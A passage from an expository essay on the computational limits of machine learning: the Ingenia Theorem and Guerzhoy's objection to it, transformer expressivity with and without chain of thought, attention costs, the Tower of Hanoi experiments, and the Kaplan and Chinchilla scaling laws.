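The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are strings of n bits, each labeled with a single bit, and programs have a size limit k. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit, however slow, beats 50 percent by more than a negligible amount. The problem is to determine which of these is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard.

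Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show that she could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations, the labels as behaviours and k as the limit on program size, and run the method on samples.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times, because the method may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
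4. If that program clearly beats 50 percent, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

If no program within the limit can beat chance, the test almost never gives a false positive. If a perfect program exists, the method will eventually find one that beats chance. The number of repetitions grows only polynomially, so the whole procedure would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Therefore, if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, even by algorithms that use random numbers, neither does AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

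#### What its authors infer

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any existing AI system was built in a limited time, so it cannot have solved an intractable problem and must behave unlike a person in exponentially many situations. They describe such systems as "decoys" for anyone trying to understand the mind. If a system seems human-like, they say, nobody has tested it critically enough.

They extend this to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could efficiently build the pieces and join them, they could efficiently build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

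Van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence, and they advise psychologists not to use AI systems in place of human participants. The prediction depends on the theorem, but the advice may be sound for other reasons. As van Rooij and colleagues argue, a system can give human-like answers but arrive at them quite differently from how people do.

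### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and the claim about human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently.

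The reduction depends on the assumption, stated explicitly in the appendix, that Dr. Ingenia's method works on any distribution. It feeds her method data from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which have nothing to do with people. A method that worked only on human behaviour could fail on such data without contradicting anything. The proof therefore rules out a universal learner. Theorists have known since Valiant's work that some functions are easy to compute but intractable to learn.

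Human behaviour is highly regular. For example, recorded human chess moves are almost all legal, sentences mostly follow a grammar, and photographs have edges, surfaces and objects. Each of these regularities rules out a huge number of the distributions that the theorem covers.

#### The same proof for photographs

Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. If the photographs are the situations and the labels are the behaviours, every step of the proof still holds. The proof would then imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, yet AlexNet and its successors learned to do it.

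Guerzhoy's second example is the task of learning whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for pictures of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable. The example answers a possible defense of the argument, that ImageNet is a narrow task with pictures of limited size, while human intelligence has no such limits. Since the argument gives the wrong result for a task that is certainly easy, it can't show that another task is hard.

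He also compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. Satisfying a list of logical conditions is NP-hard in general but easy if each condition mentions only two variables, so proving that the general problem is hard does not prove that a particular puzzle is hard.

Dr. Ingenia's task may be easier or harder than the real one. Simplifications such as clean data and a low target make it easier, but she also has to be ready for every distribution, which no real engineer has to be, and this may make it far harder. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the simplifications do not give the reliable lower bound on the real task's difficulty that Van Rooij and colleagues say they do.

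#### Inductive bias and no free lunch

The related no-free-lunch theorems explain why a universal learner was never a reasonable goal. Suppose a learner is trying to learn a rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, and it has seen the labels of 1,000 strings. The other 24 could have any labels, so about 16.8 million rules fit what it has seen. For each unseen string, exactly half of those rules give a 1. Averaged over all of those rules, every learner therefore scores 50 percent on the unseen strings, however clever it is and however much compute it uses.

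Learning is possible only because some rules are more likely than others in our world. A learner whose inductive bias favours the likely rules will do better in this world and worse in others. Convolutional networks do well on photographs for this reason. Guerzhoy argues that any proof about learning human intelligence would have to address the possibility that some inductive bias suits it. He accepts that nobody may ever find such a bias, but says no known theorem rules one out.

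The Ingenia Theorem allows Dr. Ingenia to use any inductive bias, but no bias is right for every distribution the data could come from when that distribution is unrestricted.

#### A limit on program size

Perfect-vs-Chance differs from the work of an AI company in another way. In Hirahara's theorem, the perfect program, if there is one, computes a parity of the input bits. He notes that the elimination method easily finds a rule that fits the data, but it is NP-hard to decide whether a short program can express such a rule. An engineer who only wants accurate predictions could allow a somewhat longer program and solve these examples quickly.

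If Dr. Ingenia buys more memory, the larger limit counts as a new problem under the theorem, with new data that are hard for that limit. Real data stay the same when a company buys more memory. Removing the size limit would not make every distribution learnable, because the functions that Kearns and Valiant studied are hard for programs of any practical size. But a proof based on those functions would depend on ciphers being secure, and it would still have to connect the functions to human behaviour.

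#### What would follow from a sound theorem

Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would not support all of the paper's conclusions, because a growth rate alone does not put situations of any particular size out of reach. A company that trains a model for a few months may get one that handles situations of the size people deal with, without having found an efficient method for situations of every size.

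Language models already do well, by the theorem's low standard, at one large class of human behaviour. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 50 of them would be natural at some point in a text. Guessing would produce a natural one 0.1 percent of the time, and current models do far better. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as situations get longer and longer, but for the same reason the theorem can't show that the models must fail. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that human abilities have no upper limit in principle. In practice, though, people also fail when a sentence or a calculation becomes too long.

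#### What Guerzhoy does not prove

Guerzhoy's objection removes an argument that human-like intelligence is intractable to learn, but he does not claim that it is tractable. He says nobody has shown whether the structure of human behaviour makes learning easy or hard. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the Ingenia Theorem, published Guerzhoy's original criticism of it in 2026. Guerzhoy (2026) restated the criticism in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a survey of sceptical arguments. He says van Rooij and colleagues proved only that, under standard assumptions, some distributions that are easy to sample from are intractable to learn. Van Rooij and Guest's article of the same year repeats the theorem's conclusion, and its main text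 does not answer his criticism. On the evidence so far, Guerzhoy is correct, and the Ingenia Theorem gives no reason to expect machine learning to fall short of human intelligence.

### What a valid proof would need

#### Proving that it is intractable

Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour, though not a complete one. It might be enough to find a family of situations of increasing size that people can handle, and to show that any method that learned to imitate people in those situations could also break a cipher.

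With enough time and paper, a person can follow the steps of a cipher or any other algorithm, so human behaviour seems to include functions that are intractable to learn. Guerzhoy gives several reasons why this argument may fail. People can hold very little in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. If the data leave out the steps or a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but that is hardly a failure of intelligence. People also mostly carry out algorithms that somebody has already written down, and if the data contain Python code for the same algorithm, a learner can use it. A proof of intractability would have to identify behaviour that is hard to learn from natural data and that matters in its own right.

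The proof would also need the right assumption about hardness. Hirahara describes a result by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao about learners that, like real ones, may answer with any efficient program. If a widely held belief about complexity classes is true, a common type of reduction, which fixes all its questions to the learner in advance, cannot prove that this kind of learning is NP-hard. The more promising route is to assume that certain problems are hard on average, as cryptographers do. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP problems are hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts noisy data well. Results like this bring the theory closer to typical data, but they do not link the hard distributions to anything people do.

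The existence of humans is a difficulty for any such proof. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ. This argument is a little hasty, because evolution had to solve the problem at only one size and had perhaps 10^41 operations available. Dr. Ingenia's task also differs from evolution's, because it requires copying the behaviour of existing people.

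Children are a closer comparison, since they learn to behave like people largely by living among them. Anyone trying to prove that no machine could do the same with a feasible amount of computation would have to explain why engineers can't find an inductive bias that works about as well as the one children inherit.

#### Proving that it is tractable

A proof in the other direction would also need a description of human behaviour, a learning algorithm and a limit on how long the algorithm takes to learn that behaviour. Nobody has come close to such a proof, but Hirahara and Nanashima have identified, without unproven assumptions, which random sequences an efficient method can learn to predict. Whether a sequence is learnable depends on how far a program can compress it by predicting each item from the ones before it. They have also constructed a method that predicts as well as any other efficient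 one, a guarantee similar to the one Levin's search gives for solving puzzles.

A language model's loss measures how far the model could compress text, so every fall in the loss is evidence that part of what people write is learnable in this sense. But the loss doesn't show how much of what remains is real unpredictability and how much is patterns that take too much computation to find. For example, someone who saw only the flat loss curve of a model trained on parity would mistake an exact rule for noise.

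Theory can also lag far behind practice. SAT solvers, programs that look for ways to satisfy lists of logical conditions, work well on many large industrial problems. Guerzhoy, in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, notes that there is still no formal account of what makes a SAT solver good. This is so even though SAT solvers have a precise task and a computer can check their solutions, advantages that human-level language lacks. Guerzhoy thinks that if a system ever achieves human-level language, somebody will demonstrate it before anyone proves it possible.

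## What a transformer can compute, with and without reasoning steps

Training can only find a program that the network can run. The transformers behind today's language models do a limited amount of sequential computation for each token they produce. Complexity theorists have worked out fairly precisely what this limit excludes, and how far a model can overcome it by writing out intermediate steps. Some popular arguments that language models must fail at hard tasks depend on the limit but leave out the effect of these steps.

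### A fixed number of steps for each token

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates its representation of every token by drawing on the tokens before it, an operation called attention, and then processes the result. It handles all the input tokens at the same time, but it has to compute the layers in order. A model with 100 layers therefore goes through 100 rounds of calculation before it produces a token, whether the input is a greeting or a long logic puzzle. Wider layers increase the amount of calculation in each round but not the number of rounds.

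The transformer's design suits graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. A recurrent network takes more sequential steps on longer text, but this also makes it slow to train.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made the limit exact by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output, and it corresponds to a program's running time on an idealised, fully parallel computer (*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, 2021). The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input's length and a depth that does not grow with that length. The gates can be AND, OR and NOT, or threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can,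 for example, multiply and divide long numbers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately and stores its internal numbers with limited precision. For an input of n tokens, they allow each number to have a length in bits proportional to log n. Some earlier researchers had assumed infinitely precise numbers when they described transformers as universal computers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the same bound holds even with far more precision than any practical machine could use.

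The circuit value problem probably lies outside TC⁰. The task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its inputs. Working through the gates in order takes about as many steps as there are gates, but each gate may depend on earlier ones, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. If TC⁰ contained this problem, it would contain every problem in P. Most theorists think TC⁰ does not contain all of P. If they are right, no transformer can solve the circuit value problem at every size without writing intermediate steps. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, or even the weaker claim that it differs from NP.

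The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited size, so a model with 100 layers may still correctly evaluate a circuit 30 gates deep. The theorem also doesn't rule out a shallow network whose width grows exponentially with input size, though nobody could build or train one for large inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, the parallelism that made scaling practical also restricts what the model can compute in one pass. They also mention a more hopeful possibility, though they have no evidence for it, that the restriction is a useful inductive bias because it rules out functions the model might otherwise learn.

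### Writing out the steps

A model can read the tokens it has already written when it produces the next one. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of working, known as a chain of thought, can therefore perform 100,000 sequential rounds of calculation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how much this adds to what a transformer can compute.

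In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer uses attention to look up the last symbol the machine wrote there. A chain of t tokens is therefore enough to simulate t steps of the machine.

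There is also an upper limit. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a short input and a chain of 10,000 tokens, a transformer can thus do anything that takes a Turing machine 10,000 steps, but nothing that takes much more than 100 million. The results for chains of different lengths are:

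| Tokens written before answering an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best; probably not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Any task that requires reading the input once and keeping track of a fixed number of possible states |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

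Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for fixed-precision numbers. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of these results, reports that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought can be any length.

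The transformer's design does not by itself rule out any computation, as long as the model can write enough reasoning tokens, but the number needed may be very large. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² tokens has a million and a chain of n³ has a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably intractable in practice.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, and the proofs construct them by hand, but they give no reason to think that training would find them. Transformers may therefore be able to compute anything in P and still fail to learn a simple rule. Parity, for example, is in TC⁰ because a shallow circuit of threshold gates can compute it, but learning it from final answers alone can take an infeasible number of training steps.

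### Steps that more chips cannot shorten

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that, for many important problems, progress requires longer chains of computation and not just more parallel computation. They introduce the claim with sudoku. Solving a hundred easy sudokus may take as much calculation as solving one very hard one. A hundred people could finish the easy ones a hundred times faster by taking one each, but they would help much less with the hard one if each number depended on the numbers before it.

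They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit can solve it with polynomial width and a depth that grows only as a power of log n. This is a stricter test than lying outside TC⁰. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is black or white and eight rules determine the next row from the current one. Finding the colour of a cell a thousand rows down apparently requires working out the rows in between. Predicting the motion of colliding particles is similar, because engineers could in principle build a computer out of billiard balls, and predicting the balls' motion would mean carrying out the computer's calculation.

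The hypothesis matters to the dispute about scaling because a total in FLOP does not show how much of the work happened in sequence. Suppose a model takes a hundredth of a second to write a token. A chain of a million tokens then takes nearly three hours. Buying more of the same chips allows more chains to run at once but does not finish this one any sooner. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, gives the general limit. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole job more than ten times faster. This may be one reason Naam found shrinking returns when many AI agents worked on the same problem.

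Liu and colleagues' argument that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial is weaker. They note that a school problem resembles a circuit of arithmetic operations, and evaluating arbitrary circuits of that kind is probably serial. But a school problem with eight dependent steps has fewer steps than a large model has layers. They also cite evidence that one long chain of reasoning scores better on mathematics tests than a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. That fits the hypothesis, but a longer chain also lets a model detect a mistake and start again, which would help even on problems that are not serial.

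They say their argument covers only exact answers in the worst case. For problems harder than those in P, the exponential amount of work matters more than the order in which it is done. They also point out that adding depth or recurrence tends to make a network harder to train. Chain of thought avoids some of that difficulty because it adds steps without adding layers.

### What attention costs

Each new token also takes more compute as the chain grows, because attention compares it with every earlier token. Over a text of N tokens, attention compares about N²/2 pairs, or roughly 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) gives the total computation as on the order of N²·d + N·d², where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The second term is larger until N is about as large as d, which is typically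 several thousand, so the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token can ignore attention when texts are short.

Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in 2023 that no method can compute attention in far fewer than N² steps, even approximately, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is roughly that no method of satisfying lists of logical conditions is much faster, in the worst case, than trying every combination. Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that whether a faster approximation is possible depends on the size of the numbers inside the attention calculation. If they are small enough, a method that takes little more than N steps gives a good approximation. If they are larger, any method needs roughly N² steps, again assuming the hypothesis.

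The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI says its AI has disproved. If the disproof is correct, both hypotheses are false and these lower bounds are no longer justified. Attention might still need quadratic time, but showing that would require a different argument.

Developers can instead give up exact attention. State space models, for instance, compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to N. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) shows that, under the same hypothesis, any such saving leaves a model unable to do some tasks that a standard transformer can do. One is finding the most similar pair in a collection of documents. With 10,000 documents there are about 50 million pairs, and under the hypothesis any method needs work that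 grows roughly as the square of the number of documents. A model that does less work than that must fail on large enough collections, whatever its design or parameters.

Most text does not require comparing every part with every other part, so a model that uses less compute may perform almost as well in ordinary use. Outside help, such as an external memory, can also restore some of the abilities it lacks. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), state space models with an external memory learned to evaluate networks of logical steps, then handled networks of 1,000 nodes, much larger than those they had trained on.

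### Claims that language models must fail

#### Counting operations

Sikka and Sikka use the cost of attention to argue that language models cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity. A model's pass over an input of a given length takes a fixed number of operations, regardless of content. They counted about 109 billion for a small Llama model and an input of 17 tokens, and reason that the model cannot carry out a task that requires more steps than this. Their theorem states that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, smaller than N, whose cost grows as n³ or faster.

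The argument is correct that a computation can't finish in fewer steps than it needs. But for a task that takes n³ steps, the numbers don't support the theorem at ordinary prompt lengths. Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only when the prompt has more than d tokens, and d is usually in the thousands. In a 17-token prompt, n is at most 16, so n³ is at most 4,096, far below 109 billion.

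A more basic problem is that N²·d measures the computation in a single pass, and a model makes another pass for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka say they intuitively don't believe reasoning models escape the limit, because the basic operation is the same and the token budget is too small for many complex tasks. The first reason would also imply that a computer chip cannot run long programs, since a chip does only a little work in each cycle. It conflicts with Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a transformer can solve any problem in P if it writes enough steps. The second reason is sound for some tasks, but it concerns how many tokens a model is allowed to use rather than what a language model can do.

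Tools remove much of the effect of the remaining limits. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method, far more than a model could sensibly write out. But a model can write a short program to do it, and an ordinary computer will run the program in about a second. Running programs is a large part of what people mean by an AI agent, so a theorem about agents has to account for it.

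Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents cannot check each other's work. To confirm that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, they say, an agent without shortcuts would have to compare it with about 10^17 others. A textbook method from the 1960s can confirm this in roughly 400 million steps by storing the best way to cover each subset of the cities. Some tasks, such as listing every possible 100-word sentence, are too large for any feasible computation, but a model can report that the task is too long instead of hallucinating.

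They concede that several models together can do more than one model alone. Their advice to take great care with language models when accuracy matters is reasonable, especially for a model that has to answer immediately and without tools.

#### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment from Apple in support of their view. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves.

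The researchers compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of different sizes, and took 25 answers at each size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, around eight or nine discs for the Tower of Hanoi, both scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token budget left. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

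Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 discs would fill roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the budget. Several models nearly always succeeded when asked instead for a short program that prints those moves, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also noted that the river-crossing puzzle, one of the other three, has no solution at the larger sizes Apple had used, so models were marked as failing on puzzles that cannot be solved.

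Both corrections are right, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and the towers of more than 12 discs. But output length doesn't explain the collapse. A ten-disc tower takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake after about 100 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models end their output early. Stopping early can explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start.

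A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, its chance of a perfect solution is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves:

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

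Nothing about the model changes from one row to the next, yet the column for 99 percent looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea with ten discs whose labels were shuffled to keep models from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. This would also explain why giving models the algorithm did not help, since knowing the method does not prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

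This does not explain everything Apple found. In the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of that puzzle in training. If they are right, the result supports Chollet's complaint that models do best on problems similar to their training data, and it is more worrying for the prospects of general intelligence than the failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

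Neither finding confirms a limit from complexity theory. The Tower of Hanoi takes exponentially many moves, but each move is easy to work out. The number of times 2 divides k determines which disc moves at step k, so one can find that disc without playing the earlier moves. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so the third-smallest disc moves at step 12. The puzzle is therefore not inherently serial, and the TC⁰ results do not predict that a transformer should fail at it.

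Later systems have gone much further with the same puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without special training in reasoning. Each call to a model covered one move. The system repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes, and it threw out badly formatted answers as a sign of confusion. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

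p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99 percent and the lead is three votes, the chance of completing every move without an error is about 34 percent. With a lead of four, it is 99 percent. A little extra compute on each step can therefore make a very long chain reliable, if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. However, the researchers had already divided the task into single moves, and in research or business, finding the right steps is often the hard part.

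*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether models fail at long computations even when their mistakes cannot accumulate. Models had to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time from examples. At each stage, the researchers gave them the correct earlier terms, but the models still had to cancel the effect of all those terms on the examples before they could find the next one. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the number of terms grew, in both small and frontier models, though the small ones failed sooner.

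Each stage has a polynomial-time method, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem some transformer could carry it out with enough written steps. The tested models did not do so reliably by themselves, but their accuracy no longer collapsed when they could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning. That is a fair way to study what happens inside a model, but people also use paper and computers for long calculations, and working out which program to write is much of the intellectual work.

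## What scaling laws say about the price of improvement

Even if a transformer can represent and learn a skill, training it may take too much compute to be practical. Scaling laws are the main evidence about how much compute is needed. They relate loss to compute, so they also give the compute required for any further reduction in loss. Both supporters and critics of scaling cite them.

### The first law for language models

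Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Amodei was one of the authors. Loss fell smoothly as they increased parameters, data or compute, provided that the other two did not hold the model back. For compute spent in the best way, they found

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

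Here L is the average loss per token, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. The formula makes a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it fitted the results over about eight orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

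These figures refer to the total loss, which includes an irreducible part, so the line has to bend at some point. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this and estimated that it would happen by about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows, so at least one of the laws must fail by then. Epoch's figure for the largest training run in September 2025, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is nearly 600 times higher, so the formula is unsuitable for estimating how much compute a modern model needs.

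Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

### Chinchilla and its formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with the formula

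L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss.

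To find the five unknown numbers, a computer starts with a guess, predicts the loss of every training run, and then adjusts the numbers to reduce the total error. Large errors count for less than in ordinary least-squares fitting, so a few odd runs cannot dominate the result. Because this search can get stuck on a poor answer, Hoffmann and colleagues started it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the approach as still widely used.

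Their own fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Corrected fit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| Standard error of the corrected fit | 0.03 | 125 | 1,293 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

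The original program averaged the misses instead of adding them up. The resulting number was so small that the search stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the error margins far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used another method to read the same figure and found that the margin on one exponent should be over forty times wider than reported.

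The correction did not change the practical advice. If training takes 6 × N × D operations, the formula gives the lowest loss for each compute budget when N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model that used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, limited size adds about 0.05 to Gopher's reducible loss and limited data adds about 0.13. Each adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's, for a slightly lower total, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

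#### Why the two laws disagreed

The mistakes that led Kaplan's team to recommend oversized models mostly affected their experiments on small models. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) showed that much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a small share of a large model but a big share of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of the Chinchilla formula, at the model sizes Kaplan's team had used, they got a result close to Kaplan's recommendation.

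Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the older experiments with over 900 training runs, making one correction at a time. Before any corrections, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84 or 0.86, depending on the dataset. Counting the work done in the final layer brought the exponent down to about 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period of slower learning that had been too long for small models, brought it to 0.60. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to about 0.50, which matches Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to a different setting, the rate at which learning slows down during a run, but it had little effect on the best model size.

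This disagreement gives some support to Marcus's warning that scaling laws are only observations. Two careful groups fitted smooth curves to hundreds of runs, and one set of curves led to bad recommendations when companies extrapolated from it. But the disagreement also has an explanation that favours such laws, because the two groups' results nearly agreed once researchers measured the same things in the same way.

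### What it costs to halve the loss

If both terms in the Chinchilla formula shrink together, the reducible loss falls as C^−a, where

a = αβ / (α + β)

The corrected values give a = 0.178. This is about half of α or β because additional compute is split between more parameters and more data. Cutting the reducible loss by a factor of k then takes k^(1/a) times as much compute.

Porian and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.1 in their own experiments, which were smaller and used a simpler training schedule. The next table shows the effect of this difference. Its third column assumes the largest training runs grow fivefold every year.

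| Scaling exponent | Compute to halve reducible loss | Years at fivefold growth | Compute to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.178 (corrected Chinchilla fit) | 49 times | 2.4 | 415,000 times |
| 0.154 (from the rounded exponents Hoffmann and colleagues printed) | 90 times | 2.8 | 3.1 million times |
| 0.1 (Porian and colleagues) | about 1,000 times | 4.3 | 10 billion times |
| 0.093 (slightly lower, for comparison) | about 1,700 times | 4.6 | 57 billion times |

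Compute may be growing more slowly than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1 times a year for notable models. At that rate, a halving that requires 90 times the compute takes 3.2 years instead of 2.8.

Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 does not belong in this table because it describes total loss rather than reducible loss. The exponent for total loss equals the exponent for reducible loss multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. If a third of a small model's loss is reducible, 0.178 becomes 0.059, which is close to Kaplan's figure. As a model approaches the floor, that share shrinks and the total loss seems to stop improving, even if the reducible part is still falling at the same rate.

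#### A polynomial of high degree

k^(1/a) is a polynomial in k, with a degree between about 5.6 and 10, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential. Valiant's definition of efficient learning permits this kind of dependence on error. So far, ordinary text has not been as hard to learn as ciphers or parities. A curve fitted over a limited range cannot prove that the growth will stay polynomial, but it supports Guerzhoy's point that human behaviour may be far easier to learn than the worst case.

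Compute requirements that grow as a polynomial of degree 6 or 10 still become very large. The chemistry method that Naam described, which takes N^7 steps, is a fair comparison. With a million times more compute, it can handle systems only about seven times larger. The same increase would cut the reducible loss of a learner with an exponent of 0.154 by a factor of about eight.

#### An uncertain floor

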